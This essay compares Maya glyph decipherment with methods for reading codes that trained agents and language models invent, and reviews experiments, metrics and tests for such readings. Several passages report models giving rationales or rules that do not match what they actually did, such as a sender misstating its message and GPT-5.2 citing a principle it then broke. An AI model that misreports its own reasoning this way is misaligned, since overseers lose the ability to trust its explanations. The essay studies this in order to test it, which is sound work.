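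About thirty Mayan languages survive, and linguists can reconstruct older words by comparing them. "Snake", for example, is *chan* in Ch'ol, *kàan* in Yucatec and *kan* in Mopan. Because sounds change in regular ways, these forms point to an original *kaan*. Linguists can therefore reject a reading that produces no Mayan word, or one in a form that the language could not have had when the scribe was writing.

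Separate researchers can also use the Mayan languages to reach the same answer. Stuart reports that Stephen Houston and Barbara MacLeod independently read a sign group on painted pots as a word for a drinking cup, connecting it with *uch'* and *uk'*, the verbs for "drink" in two branches of the language family.

But comparing a reading with thirty languages also gives a careless decipherer more chances to find a false match. Suppose a wrong reading has a one in twenty chance of matching a suitable word in any one language. If the languages were unrelated, the chance of at least one match in thirty would be 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 79 percent. Related languages share many words, so the real figure would be lower, but the risk remains. Sound changes reduce it because a decipherer has to explain why the word has the right form for the period. Zender does this for *k'es*. The forms in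 Ch'orti', Mopan and Q'eqchi' differ in the same ways as their words for "green", which is some evidence that these languages inherited the word instead of borrowing it from one another.

The list that gave Zender his first clue comes from a manuscript linked to Diego de Landa, a sixteenth-century Spanish friar. Landa seems to have read out the names of Spanish letters while a Maya scribe wrote down the syllables he heard. For the letter *d*, called *de*, the scribe wrote *te* because his language had no *d* sound. The manuscript also gives the names of the days and months. It rules out readings that give the listed signs quite different sounds. It also rules out the theory that Maya writing had no signs for sounds.

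Charles Brasseur de Bourbourg, who published Diego de Landa's record of Maya signs in 1864, thought the signs were an ordinary alphabet. Philipp Valentini later dismissed the record as a Spanish invention. The surviving pages are copies of lost originals, but the month signs closely match carvings made centuries earlier, so at least these came from someone who knew the script.

Maya scribes could write a word with a single sign, spell it out in syllables or combine the two. They sometimes replaced the sign read as *KAAN*, "snake", with the syllables *ka-nu*, or added *ka* or *nu* to it. Critics of this reading have objected that the sign looks more like a toad or a bat, but these spellings support the sound whatever animal the sign shows. Researchers can also use such spellings to reject a value that fits a word in one place but clashes with how scribes spelled that word elsewhere.

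Zender, Beliaev and Davletshin used the same kind of evidence to correct the reading of a sign that scholars thought they had identified long before. The sign sometimes replaces *wa* at the end of a word, which suggests a *w*, and it often appears among syllables with *e*. Only *we* fits both patterns, as Zender and Beliaev had separately recognised. Scribes sometimes broke their spelling habits. At Copan, one wrote *o-ke* for *okel*, "feet", leaving out the final *l*. As in Linear B, such omissions give a decipherer more freedom in choosing a reading, so it matters that scribes made similar omissions in words whose readings are secure.

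Even with this help, some common words remain in dispute. Mora-Marín (2023) describes three current readings of a frequent group of signs known as the Initial Sign Collocation. Some scholars read it as *alay*, a pointing word like "this", others as *'a'lay*, a verb for reporting speech, and others as *ay*, "there is". The three words sound much alike, so knowing roughly how the signs sounded has not settled what they mean.

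## Translations of codes that trained agents invent

Zender had 15 reasonably secure examples of the Maya syllable *me*, whereas a researcher who trains two agents to play a referential game can record thousands of messages, each with the exact object that the sender was describing. These objects help to interpret the messages as the drawings on the tripod tablet help to interpret its words. But anyone can see that the tablet shows pots with handles, while an agent may be responding to something in a picture that no person would notice.

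### Agents that succeed on random noise

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt a game that other researchers had used to look for word-like symbols. The sender and receiver got the same two photographs of different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knew which one was the target and sent one of 100 symbols, and the receiver then picked a photograph. After training, the best pair of agents was right practically every time.

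If the symbols stood for kinds of object, the agents should have failed on pictures that showed no objects. Bouchacourt and Baroni tested this by replacing the photographs with random noise. The receiver still picked the target 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a second version of the game, the two agents saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, which should have pushed them to communicate about a kind, such as beavers, rather than a particular photograph. Agents trained this way still scored 87 percent on noise.

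In another check, the experimenters took pairs of noise images and made each image the target in turn. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 percent of the pairs. This suggests that a symbol expresses a comparison between the two images, as "the brighter one" does in English. If so, a table that translated each symbol as a kind of object would be wrong, even if one symbol often happened to appear with beavers.

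Success on noise doesn't prove that the agents ignored the objects in real photographs, since they could have used both the objects and the kind of information available in noise. But their internal representations also suggest that they ignored the objects. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 (the maximum is 1) before the sender processed them and −0.27 afterwards. The similarity between photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. The results of the second game were less clear, because pictures from the same broad class, such as mammals, did not become less similar.

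Later researchers made the game harder to give agents more reason to describe what a picture shows. In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021), the receiver must find the target in a batch of 128 images. The paper investigates what stops a code from becoming a set of "hashes", arbitrary labels computed from an image's fine detail.

### New combinations in tangled codes

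Photographs make it hard to know what an agent is responding to, so some researchers use objects that are just lists of attributes. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which the receiver must reconstruct the object from the message. In one setting, there were 10,000 objects, each with two attributes that could take 100 values, and each message had three symbols.

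The experimenters kept a tenth of the combinations of attribute values out of training. For example, agents might train on blue triangles and red circles, then first see a blue circle in the test. With 100 values per attribute, many pairs of agents described more than 98 percent of the new objects correctly. With only ten values per attribute, the pairs failed on new combinations.

A person would manage this by having one word for "blue" and another for "circle". To see whether the agents did the same, Chaabouni and colleagues used a measure called positional disentanglement. Each position in the message gets a score of

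(*I*<sub>1</sub> − *I*<sub>2</sub>) ÷ *H*

where *I*<sub>1</sub> is how much the symbol there reveals about the attribute it tells us most about, *I*<sub>2</sub> is how much it reveals about the runner-up, and *H* is how much the symbol varies. All three are in bits (one bit answers one evenly balanced yes-or-no question). The code's score is the average over its positions.

In the earlier game with two colours and two shapes, suppose the first symbol gives the colour. It provides one bit of information about colour and none about shape, so it scores (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1. If the second symbol gives the shape, it also scores 1, and so does the whole code. But in most of the perfect codes, one symbol means something like "red circle or blue square". On its own, that symbol provides no information about colour or shape, so it scores 0 and the code scores 0.5, even though the agents win every round.

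Chaabouni and colleagues found that codes with more than 98 percent accuracy on new combinations of attributes had compositionality scores from 0.02 to 0.72. One pair of agents passed 99 percent with a score of 0.05. Agents can therefore describe new combinations in a code that has no separate symbol for each attribute. Nine in ten codes that scored above 0.5 reached at least 80 percent accuracy on new combinations. New receivers also learned codes with higher scores faster.

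The held-out objects in this experiment were new to the agents, and the test showed that the agents' code could describe them. It did not test a reading of the code, because nobody had proposed one. A new text in an ancient script tests only the decipherer, since nobody doubts that a scribe could write something new. With agents, we have to ask whether the experimenters kept the test material from the agents, from the person making the reading, or from both.

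### Matching symbols to human concepts

Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, produced a table of sign values. In their game, the sender describes what a group of targets has in common, such as being red triangles, and the receiver has to pick out every target from a larger set. They used two collections of objects, one with pictures of coloured shapes and 17 concepts for shape, colour and position, and the other with 100,000 artificial objects and 50 concepts.

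Their method works in three steps:

1. Count how often each symbol appears in a message about each concept.
2. Pair symbols with concepts, using each symbol and each concept at most once, so that the chosen pairs have the highest total count.
3. Divide that total by the number of symbols in the messages or concepts in the descriptions, taking whichever is larger in each round.

The resulting score is

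CBM = Σ*q* ÷ *Q*

where *q* is the count for each chosen pair and *Q* is the number from step 3. A score of 1 means that every symbol always appears with its own concept.

For example, suppose the sender describes a blue triangle with symbols 1 and 2, and a red triangle with symbols 2 and 3. Symbol 2 occurs with "triangle" twice, and no other pairing occurs more than once. The best table is 1 = blue, 2 = triangle and 3 = red. Its pairs occur 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 times, and the two messages have four symbols in total, so the score is 4 ÷ 4 = 1.

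Suppose the sender had instead used symbols 1 and 2 for the blue triangle and 3 and 4 for the red one. The two messages share no symbols, so there is no reason to think any symbol means "triangle". The method can still pair 1 with blue, 2 with triangle and 3 with red, which gives a score of 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. A small corpus makes a high score easy to reach, as it did for readers of the Phaistos Disc.

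Carmeli and colleagues found this effect in their own results. Sets of 100 examples gave higher scores than larger sets, and the scores settled only above about 500 examples. Even then, they scored the table on the same examples they used to make it. A proper test would make the table from half the messages, leave it unchanged, and count how often it is right on the other half. In the first example above, the table predicts that symbol 3 will appear when the sender describes a red circle, which the next message could disprove.

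The highest score in the main experiments was 0.73, when every description used one concept. With four concepts per description, the scores for the artificial objects fell to 0.23 and 0.24. High accuracy in the game did not guarantee a good match. In one experiment with very few limits on the messages, the agents were 99 percent accurate but used 3,899 different symbols for 17 concepts.

The one-to-one rule also excludes some good codes, such as those in which a symbol means "not grey" or two symbols have a meaning only when used together. The method in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) allows for both. It repeatedly finds the piece of message and the piece of meaning that are most strongly associated, records the pair and deletes it from the corpus. In one code, it found that the sequence 3, 6 went with "not grey" and 6, 12, 6, 12 with "green or yellow".

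Nobody knows the correct table for an invented code, so Boldt and Mortensen tested the program on artificial languages whose tables they had generated themselves, much as one might test a decipherer on a script that others can already read. The program recovered the pairs in those tables much better than older methods did, though it performed poorly on small corpora. These results give some reason to trust the method, but a particular table can still be wrong if the agents' code works in a way that the artificial languages did not.

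In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, Zhang (2026) tested whether an invented code's symbols carry information about the sender's situation, without trying to give each symbol a meaning. Two agents on a five-by-five grid had to reach a treasure together. Each was given its own position and the treasure's, but not its partner's, and could send one of four symbols at every step. Zhang then trained a separate program, called a probe, to infer the sender's situation from its symbols. The probe was right 58 percent of the time (give or take 5 points), compared with 25 percent for guessing and 100 percent with a code that Zhang had designed.

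The invented symbols therefore seem to carry some information about the situations Zhang had in mind. The rest could be noise or information about something else. Zhang does not report holding any messages out of the probe's training, and 25 percent is the right comparison only if the four situations were equally common. The result also doesn't show that the partner acted on this information. Testing that would require experiments that alter the messages.

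Another approach is to train agents to invent codes that are easier to read. In *CTD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) did this in two stages. The sender first learned single concepts by describing what several objects, such as a blue circle and a blue square, had in common. It then had to combine the symbols it had learned to describe whole objects. No combination in the test had appeared in training, and on several datasets the agents achieved perfect accuracy with a perfectly tidy code. But the researchers chose the concepts for the first stage and set the message length to match the number of concepts, so the agents had much less freedom to invent.

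### Extracting rules from messages

Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, look for patterns in whole messages. They trained ten senders and ten receivers on a referential game with pictures. One set of pictures shows two shapes, each of five possible kinds, in one of four arrangements, which makes 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 combinations. Their program then extracts rules in four steps:

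1. It groups the messages by some property of the picture, such as whether the first shape is filled in.
2. Within each group, it looks for positions where the symbol is always the same.
3. If several positions change together, it treats them as one unit.
4. It discards any position that has the same symbol in every group, since that symbol can't distinguish one picture from another.

In one version of the experiment, the messages had ten symbols, but seven of them never changed. These are the main rules for the other three.

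| Shapes in the picture | Third symbol | Ninth symbol | Tenth symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two empty circles | 12 | Varies | Varies |
| Empty squares or crosses | 12 | 10 | Varies |
| Two filled squares | Varies | Varies | 10 |
| Two filled circles | Varies | 10 | 10 |
| One filled square and one filled circle | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The program found no symbol that gave the arrangement of the shapes, which may help explain why the receivers picked the right picture only 24 percent of the time. In two other versions, they picked it 27 and 36 percent of the time. Even when a code is poor, a reading can be useful because it can help explain why the receivers do badly.

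However, these rules give the message for a known picture, and a reader needs to work out the picture from the message. The message 10, 10, 10, for example, fits all of the last three rows of the table. Some of the rules also rest on very little evidence. Two filled squares occur in only four of the 100 combinations. If a position held one of two symbols at random, it would hold the same symbol in all four cases one time in eight. With three such positions, the chance that at least one would look like a rule is about one in three.

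The agents trained on 80 of the 100 combinations and first saw the other 20 in the test. Vanderplaetse and colleagues extracted the rules from all 100 and report no test of them on held-out messages. They could have extracted the rules from 80 combinations and used them to predict the messages for the other 20.

Such a test would be harder with their second set of pictures, photographs of people, animals and round objects. The receivers were right about 95 percent of the time, and the program found between 12 and 25 rules for each sender. But for one sender, a rule needed a whole string of symbols to mark a single property, such as skateboarding. If every property has its own string, a reader who knows some of the strings can't use them to predict the others.

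### Translating messages into English

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) translated agents' whole messages into English sentences. One agent, the sender, described a photograph in six symbols from a set of 64, and another, the receiver, had to pick it out of ten. The photographs came from a public collection of about 117,000, each with five captions that people had written and the agents never saw.

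The translation system learned in three stages:

1. The researchers started with a language model that had already learned English from a large amount of text.
2. They continued its training on the agents' messages and on English captions, so that one system could handle both.
3. The system practised restoring damaged sentences and messages. It also translated messages into English and back again, and adjusted itself to recover the original. It did the same with English sentences.

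The system had no data on which caption belonged with which message, so the method is attractive for codes with no bilingual text. However, the captions gave the system strong evidence about what the messages might describe.

Levy and colleagues compared four versions of the game, which differed in the wrong pictures the receiver had to rule out. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human text, on a scale from 0 to 100. They scored each translation against the closest of the five captions.

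| Game | Wrong pictures for a giraffe | Receiver's accuracy | Test messages not seen in training | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-category | One from each of nine other categories | 78.4% | 3.20% | 9.21 |
| Category | Other giraffes | 70.5% | 0.84% | 7.41 |
| Random | Any pictures | 80.2% | 1.35% | 6.85 |
| Supercategory | Other animals, such as cows | 77.4% | 6.85% | 6.08 |

Messages from the inter-category game translated best, although the researchers had expected harder games to produce more detailed messages that would be easier to translate. They suggest that agents in the inter-category game had to convey what kind of thing the picture showed, as a caption does. The supercategory game produced the most varied messages and the worst translations.

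These scores are low, but the same system scored only 5.65 when it translated Chinese captions into English, with fewer examples to learn from. On messages from untrained agents it scored 0.07. Levy and colleagues also used CLIP, a program that rates how well a text fits a picture. Translations from the best game scored 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the meaningless messages of untrained agents and 0.29 for real captions. On that measure, the best translations closed less than a third of the gap between untrained agents' messages and human descriptions.

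The untrained agents are a rather easy control to beat, because their messages gave the system nothing to learn from. A stricter control would pair the good translations with the wrong photographs. Many captions describe a man on a court or a plate on a table, so even mismatched translations would share some words with the captions. If the mismatched translations scored 6 or 7, a score of 9 would be much less impressive.

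The test used new photographs, but at least 93 percent of the messages the agents sent had already appeared in training. The test therefore gives some evidence about whether a familiar message gets a suitable translation when the agents use it for a new photograph, but very little about whether the system could translate a new message.

Levy and colleagues also translated codes from separate training runs of the same game. They found almost no correlation between runs in the translation scores for the same test pictures, and concluded that each run had developed its own code. Random errors by the translators could also weaken the correlation, but a translation table from one run can't be trusted for another.

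### When the English is better than the translation

The system had learned to write captions, so it produced complete captions even when the message contained too little information for one. It described one picture correctly but added "and a mouse", though there was no mouse. Levy and colleagues suspect that it was padding the sentence to the usual length of a caption.

The Chinese experiment gives a clearer example because people can read the original. A caption about two zebras strolling on grassland was translated as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field". The same sentence would look just as good as a translation from an agent code, but nobody could check it against the original message.

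The phrase "lush green field" also appears in a translation from the category game, with a herd of sheep. The agents' message was symbol 55 followed by symbol 53 five times. The system translated another message from that game, symbol 44 followed by the same five 53s, as a sentence about two men playing a video game. The two translations differ in almost every word even though only the first symbol of the message changed. Levy and colleagues think that agents in this game may have been signalling features such as the camera angle, the background and the size of the object. If so, the first message might have conveyed only a green background, and the system might have added the sheep because they often appear in such pictures.

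The published examples show the system at its best, since they come from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores. Even these include errors, such as a dog on a bed translated as a child and a red bus translated as a blue one.

Talking through a bad translator wouldn't necessarily reveal its errors either. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) raises the possibility that both parties could find such a conversation natural.

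### Scoring a translation without a reference

Translators usually check a new system against a good human translation of the same text. No such translation exists for a code that agents invented. Levy and colleagues used captions, but these describe the pictures rather than translate the messages, so a perfect translation of a message about the camera angle would get a poor score.

An alternative, which Levy and colleagues propose as future work, is to translate the message into English and back into symbols, and have the receiver judge how much of the original survives. This would catch a translation that lost information, but not one that consistently turned giraffes into buses and then back into giraffes. Denamganaï identified the same problem with success in the game itself.

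Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose another method, which they call ShufflEval. They had in mind a translator for whale calls, where there is no reference and where playing sounds to the animals may harm them. It works as follows:

1. Divide a conversation into segments, for instance wherever a different animal starts to call.
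2. Translate each segment separately.
3. Put the translated segments in a different order, and ask a judge which version reads more naturally.
4. Repeat this with other orders, and count how often the judge prefers the original.

A conversation with *k* segments has *k*! − 1 wrong orders, so four segments have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 − 1 = 23. The score is the share of these that the judge finds less natural than the original order, and guessing would give 0.5. In practice, Paradise and colleagues used a language model as the judge and tried ten shuffled orders. They showed it each pair of original and shuffled versions twice, swapping their positions the second time, in case it favoured whichever came first.

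In one invented example, a young whale asks its mother to go for a dive, she replies that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, and the young whale says it was fifty. These lines make much less sense in another order. A translator that made up a plausible sentence for each segment could not make the sentences follow from one another, so its score should stay near 0.5. But if cows mostly say "I'm here. Where are you?", even a perfect translation would score about 0.5, because the order hardly matters.

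Paradise and colleagues tried the method on human languages with little written material online and on ten artificial languages, all of which had reference translations. The shuffle scores correlated highly with reference-based scores. The method would also have been useful in the Isthmian dispute, where each side decided for itself whether a translation made sense. Checking whether a translation makes more sense in the right order than in a shuffled one gives a result that can be compared with a known chance level.

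But a translator with the wrong sign values could still do well if its mistakes were consistent. If it wrote "climb" wherever the whales meant "dive", and "came down" wherever they meant "surfaced", the translated conversation would be just as orderly. The method is therefore better at detecting invented translations than wrong values. It also needs a conversation. Paradise and colleagues say it is unclear how to apply it to image captions, which have no natural order. It is equally unclear how to apply it to a referential game with one message per round.

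Researchers can also judge a translation by whether it helps someone do a task. *Translating Neuralese* (2017), an early attempt to translate agents' messages, includes two such tests. One measured whether a person could correctly infer the agent's beliefs from the translation. In the other, experimenters replayed a human player's moves and messages in a driving game, translated the messages for the agent, and measured how well the agent played.

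*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) describes a similar test for human languages. Two groups of language-model players use different languages, and a translation system translates the messages between them. The experimenters compare these games with games in a single language, with no messages and with random messages. The last comparison is especially useful because a translation that helps no more than random messages has conveyed nothing that matters to the players.

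A task reveals only the translation mistakes that affect its outcome. If a message means "zebra" but is translated as "elephant", a person using the translation to pick the target picture will still choose correctly as long as the other nine pictures show buses and tennis players.

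## Codes that language models invent and explain themselves

Diego de Landa could question scribes about Maya signs while people still wrote them, but decipherers of a dead script have no scribes to ask. Agents built on language models can both invent a code and explain it in English. Researchers can test these explanations as they would any other claimed reading.

The agents in the experiments below already know English, and the experimenters do not retrain them. The agents adapt only through the text in their prompts, such as a record of earlier rounds.

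### A sender that keeps notes

In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the language model gpt-5.4-mini play 200 rounds of a referential game, in which a sender tells a receiver which object to pick. The eight objects were each red or blue, a circle or a square, and small or large. In each round both agents saw the same four objects, and the sender's message was a few abstract symbols, such as three chosen from A, B and C. Both agents then learned the right answer. A receiver guessing at random would be right 25 percent of the time.

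Every agent saw a record of the last 20 rounds, and the five versions of the experiment differed in what else an agent could keep. The results are averages over three runs with 27 possible messages.

| Extra memory | Accuracy in the last 50 rounds | Objects that shared their usual message with another |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 75% |
| Private notebook of up to 150 words, rewritten every round | 65% | 25% |
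| Private codebook with ten slots, one edit per round | 53% | 63% |
| The same codebook plus a line for general rules | 46% | 46% |
| Public table of successful messages, compiled by the program | 83% | 25% |

The agents with codebooks did worse than those with no notes. Old and conflicting entries piled up in the slots, and the line for general rules soon repeated advice from the prompt, such as to reuse confirmed messages. Notebooks helped more when the agents had 25 possible messages, each made of two symbols from a set of five. Accuracy was then 87 percent with a notebook and 75 percent without.

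The conventions were not very stable. With 27 messages, the notebook agents reached 77 percent in rounds 101 to 150, then fell back to 65 percent. Talebirad and colleagues found senders reusing established messages for different objects, which made what the receiver had learned useless. A codebook copied in round 120 could therefore be wrong by round 180.

In one run with 25 messages, the sender's notebook listed A as red, B as small, C as blue, D as circle and E as square, with a rule to mention size only if needed. These five sign values and the rule for combining them make a proper reading, but a good score would not confirm all of it. The object that differs from the target only in size is among the three wrong candidates in 3/7 of rounds, so a reader who understood colour and shape but guessed the size would be right 4/7 + (3/7 × 1/2) = 79 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent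 for the real pair.

The receiver in that run interpreted the code differently, keeping a list of whole messages and the objects they stood for. A sender's notes are therefore weak evidence of what the receiver does with a message. Researchers can investigate that by altering the messages, even when a code has no written explanation.

### Rationales and codebooks

The agents also wrote a rationale of up to 20 words in every round. Talebirad and colleagues logged these for analysis, but neither agent saw them again. In a sample from round 7, the sender used A B A for a small blue circle, but wrote in its rationale that A B A maps to a small *red* circle and that the target was identified by elimination. That could work if the receiver already knew the messages for the other candidates. But allowing a reader to appeal to elimination whenever a sign value fails makes it very easy to explain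 away errors in a reading.

In the sample output, the symbols come before the rationale. Language models write from left to right, so the words of the rationale can't have influenced the symbols, although both may reflect some earlier reasoning. The rationale also names the target, so anyone who read it could pick the small blue circle without learning what A B A means. To test rationales fairly, a researcher would have to collect sign values from the rationales of earlier rounds and use them to read later messages with the rationales removed.

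A codebook can guide the sender because the program puts it into the prompt before the next message. The 2026 paper *When LLMs Develop Languages* extends this idea with reusable cards that list a code's symbols, grammar, rules and intended meanings. But a sender may not use its codebook. To test this, an experimenter could swap the entries for red and blue and see whether the messages change to match. The experimenter would also have to remove the record of recent rounds, or the sender could copy its old messages.

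A rationale has to be checked differently, by changing whatever it gives as the reason. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did this for explanations of ordinary model behaviour. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. An investigating agent suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" were misleading the model. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. In the same way, if a sender says it left out size because only one red circle was on show, the experimenter can add a second red circle and see whether the message changes.

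There is some reason to take models' accounts of themselves seriously. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the decision in a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure of its value is

(*A*<sub>with</sub> − *A*<sub>without</sub>) ÷ (1 − *A*<sub>without</sub>)

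where *A* is the share of correct predictions. A score of 1 means that the explanation removed every error. The models' explanations scored between 0.11 and 0.37, and they helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones.

However, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. These explanations were for ordinary decisions, not invented codes, but the sender of a code could also state a rule that it doesn't follow.

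### Lexicons for flags, photographs and shapes

In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) gave models that process both pictures and text a set of ten images. One model, the sender, invented new words for the images, learned which image was the target, and described the target as briefly as it could. For one set of made-up flags, GPT-4o defined "Rondak" as a red background with a black-outlined circle.

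The invented words could be more efficient than English. When GPT-4o played both roles with flags, descriptions about ten characters long gave 89 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for ordinary language. In the one-word version of the game with computer-drawn scenes of coloured solids, the invented language scored 57 percent and ordinary language 47, but the invented descriptions were longer, averaging 13 characters instead of 8.

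The receiver sometimes got the sender's lexicon and sometimes wrote its own for the same images. The table shows the receiver's accuracy in the one-word game with GPT-4o as the sender. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

| Images | Receiver | With its own lexicon | With the sender's lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | GPT-4o | 74% | 92% |
| Flags | Qwen2-VL | 54% | 91% |
| Photographs | GPT-4o | 98% | 97% |
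| Photographs | Qwen2-VL | 31% | 41% |
| Coloured solids | GPT-4o | 22% | 57% |
| Coloured solids | Qwen2-VL | 17% | 43% |

For flags, the lexicon gave Qwen 80 percent of the possible gain on Mayne and colleagues' measure and nearly closed the gap between the two receivers. GPT-4o needed no help with photographs, probably because it could guess what words such as "Skateflip" meant. Qwen did badly with photographs even with the lexicon, but the problem may have been Qwen rather than the lexicon, since it scored only 29 percent on GPT-4o's one-word descriptions in ordinary language.

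Familiar-looking words can also mislead. One lexicon defined "Redcross" as a white cross on a red background, as on the Swiss flag. The receiver that had this lexicon picked the right flag, but a model without it looked for a red cross and chose the wrong one. People without the lexicons identified 43 percent of flags from one-word descriptions.

GPT-4o took 99 percent of the words it used for flags from its own lexicon when it could use only one word per flag, but 45 percent when it could use five. This measure does not show whether it used the words as its lexicon defined them. Its lexicons had about eleven entries for ten images, so many words came close to being names for single images. Because the sender wrote a new lexicon for each set, the results can't show whether a word would work for an image the sender had not seen. Carmeli and colleagues also had senders merge or refine their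 lexicons over several rounds, but accuracy did not improve.

### Giving the codebook to a fresh reader

A stronger test would treat the codebook like a published decipherment:

1. Let the agents play until their accuracy levels off. Then copy the sender's codebook and allow no more changes to the copy.
2. Give the copy to a fresh model that has seen none of the exchange.
3. Show this model later messages and the candidates for each, but no rationales. Some targets should be objects that had not appeared before.
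4. Count how often it picks the target.
5. Repeat the test with no codebook, and again with the codebook's meanings shuffled among its symbols.

A fresh reader is easy to find, because a language model starts each call with no information about earlier rounds except what is in its prompt. But a copy of the sender may guess a message's meaning from habits they share, so a model from another developer is a better reader.

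The test also needs enough messages. With 50 messages and a score of 65 percent, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so a ten-point advantage over the control could easily be luck. If the score starts high and then falls, the codebook was probably right when the experimenter froze it, and the sender has since changed how it uses the code.

*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) came closest to running this test. The sender was GLM-5 and the receiver was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two models from different companies. A third model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read each player's scored rounds separately and rewrote that player's instructions. The codebooks were therefore partly the third model's work, but each player could read its own instructions when it chose a message or an object.

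In the harder game, the objects were strings of three letters and the messages were strings of eight symbols, each *p* or *w*. In the sender's rule, the letters *x*, *z*, *j*, *k*, *q* and *b* stand for the digits 0 to 5. The object *kbq* is therefore 354 in base six, or 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142. In binary that is 10001110, and with *w* for 1 and *p* for 0 the message is *wpppwwwp*.

The experimenters replayed rounds to a receiver that had its original instructions but no record of earlier play. It picked the right object out of 20 candidates 6 percent of the time. When they gave it the sender's rule, it scored 97 percent, even though it had to work out how to reverse the rule.

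The receivers' rewritten instructions, which are readings of the sender's code, were also tested on 98 objects that had not appeared in the game. With Claude Opus as the rewriter, one of ten runs produced the full rule, and that receiver scored 88 percent with its memory cleared. The other nine averaged 14 percent. In one of those nine, the rule was labeled "verified from history" and came with a warning against inventing new theories, but it wrongly split each message into three separate groups. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the rewriter, all four runs produced the full rule.

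An easier game shows why the version without a codebook matters. Each letter had its own block of three symbols, so an object with a repeated letter produced a message with a repeated block. A reader could rule out many candidates by looking for repeats, without knowing any sign values. Anand and colleagues calculated that this would give 59 percent accuracy, compared with 12.5 percent from guessing. Their receiver scored 91 percent on new objects with its memory cleared, so its instructions must have contained more than the pattern of repeats.

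### Correct rules and wrong messages

A codebook can contain a sensible rule that the sender fails to follow. In one version of the harder game, the sender's instructions contained the base-six rule, but its messages followed such a rule for only 75 percent of the objects. Instructions from another run record a typical mistake. The sender needed *ppppppwp*, the message for *xxj*, but wrote one symbol too many, and the program cut the result to *pppppwpp*. Under the rule, that message means *xxq*, so a fresh reader with a perfect codebook would get the object wrong.

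Explanations of failure can be wrong too. In one run, the rewriter added the base-six rule to the sender's instructions, then banned it at the next revision on the grounds that the receiver could not reinvent the arithmetic. But the receiver still had its original instructions and no memory, so it would have done badly with almost any code.

The table shows which parts of the fresh-reader test each study ran.

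| Part of the test | Talebirad and colleagues | Carmeli and colleagues | Anand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader with no record of earlier rounds gets the codebook | No | Yes | Yes |
| The reader is a different model from the sender | No | In some games | Yes |
| A reader also tries without the codebook | No | Yes | Yes |
| One fixed codebook faces many later messages | No | No | Yes |
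| Some objects are new | No | No | Yes, for the receivers' instructions |
| A shuffled codebook serves as a control | No | No | No |

Talebirad's team could run much of the test without playing new games, if they kept the notebooks and messages from every round. They could freeze each sender's notebook after round 150 and give it, along with the messages from the last 50 rounds, to another model. The three runs with 25 possible messages would together provide 150 messages to decode.

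## Message swaps that show what a receiver uses

A *message swap* tests whether a receiver acts on what the sender puts in a message, which even an accurate codebook can't show. The researcher gives the receiver a message that the sender produced for a different example, and keeps the receiver's instructions and question the same. If the receiver then behaves differently, something in the message caused the change. Nobody can run this test on Linear B, because no Mycenaean readers are alive to receive a swapped message.

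### Signals that nobody listens to

Agents can send informative messages that have almost no effect. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent's payoff depended on both agents' actions. The payoffs changed every round, and both agents could see them. Each agent could send a symbol before acting.

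After training, an agent's symbol gave information about the action it was about to take. Lowe and colleagues call this *positive signalling*, meaning that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. A table that translated one symbol as "I will take the first action" would have predicted actions in new games better than chance. But there was hardly any *positive listening*, where a message changes the other agent's behaviour. Changing the message made practically no difference in 89 percent of test games when the agents had two actions to choose from, and in 99.9 percent when they had eight.

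The experimenters also trained agents whose symbols a program replaced with random ones before delivery. The original symbols couldn't influence anyone, yet they were about as closely related to the sender's actions as in normal training (0.198 on the experimenters' measure, compared with 0.202). The relationship arose because one network produced both the action and the symbol. With separate networks, the measure fell to 0.028.

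Referential games largely avoid this problem because agents can't succeed in them without some code, as *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out. Whether the receiver is listening matters more when it could do well alone. Even then, positive listening is "a relatively weak demand", in the words of *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021). By Lowe and colleagues' definition, a receiver is listening if any message makes it behave differently than a blank one would, even if the message only confuses it.

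### Messages made of numbers

Most language models that work together exchange text. Some newer systems use *latent messages*, which pass between models as internal numerical vectors instead of words or discrete symbols. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, describes three main kinds:

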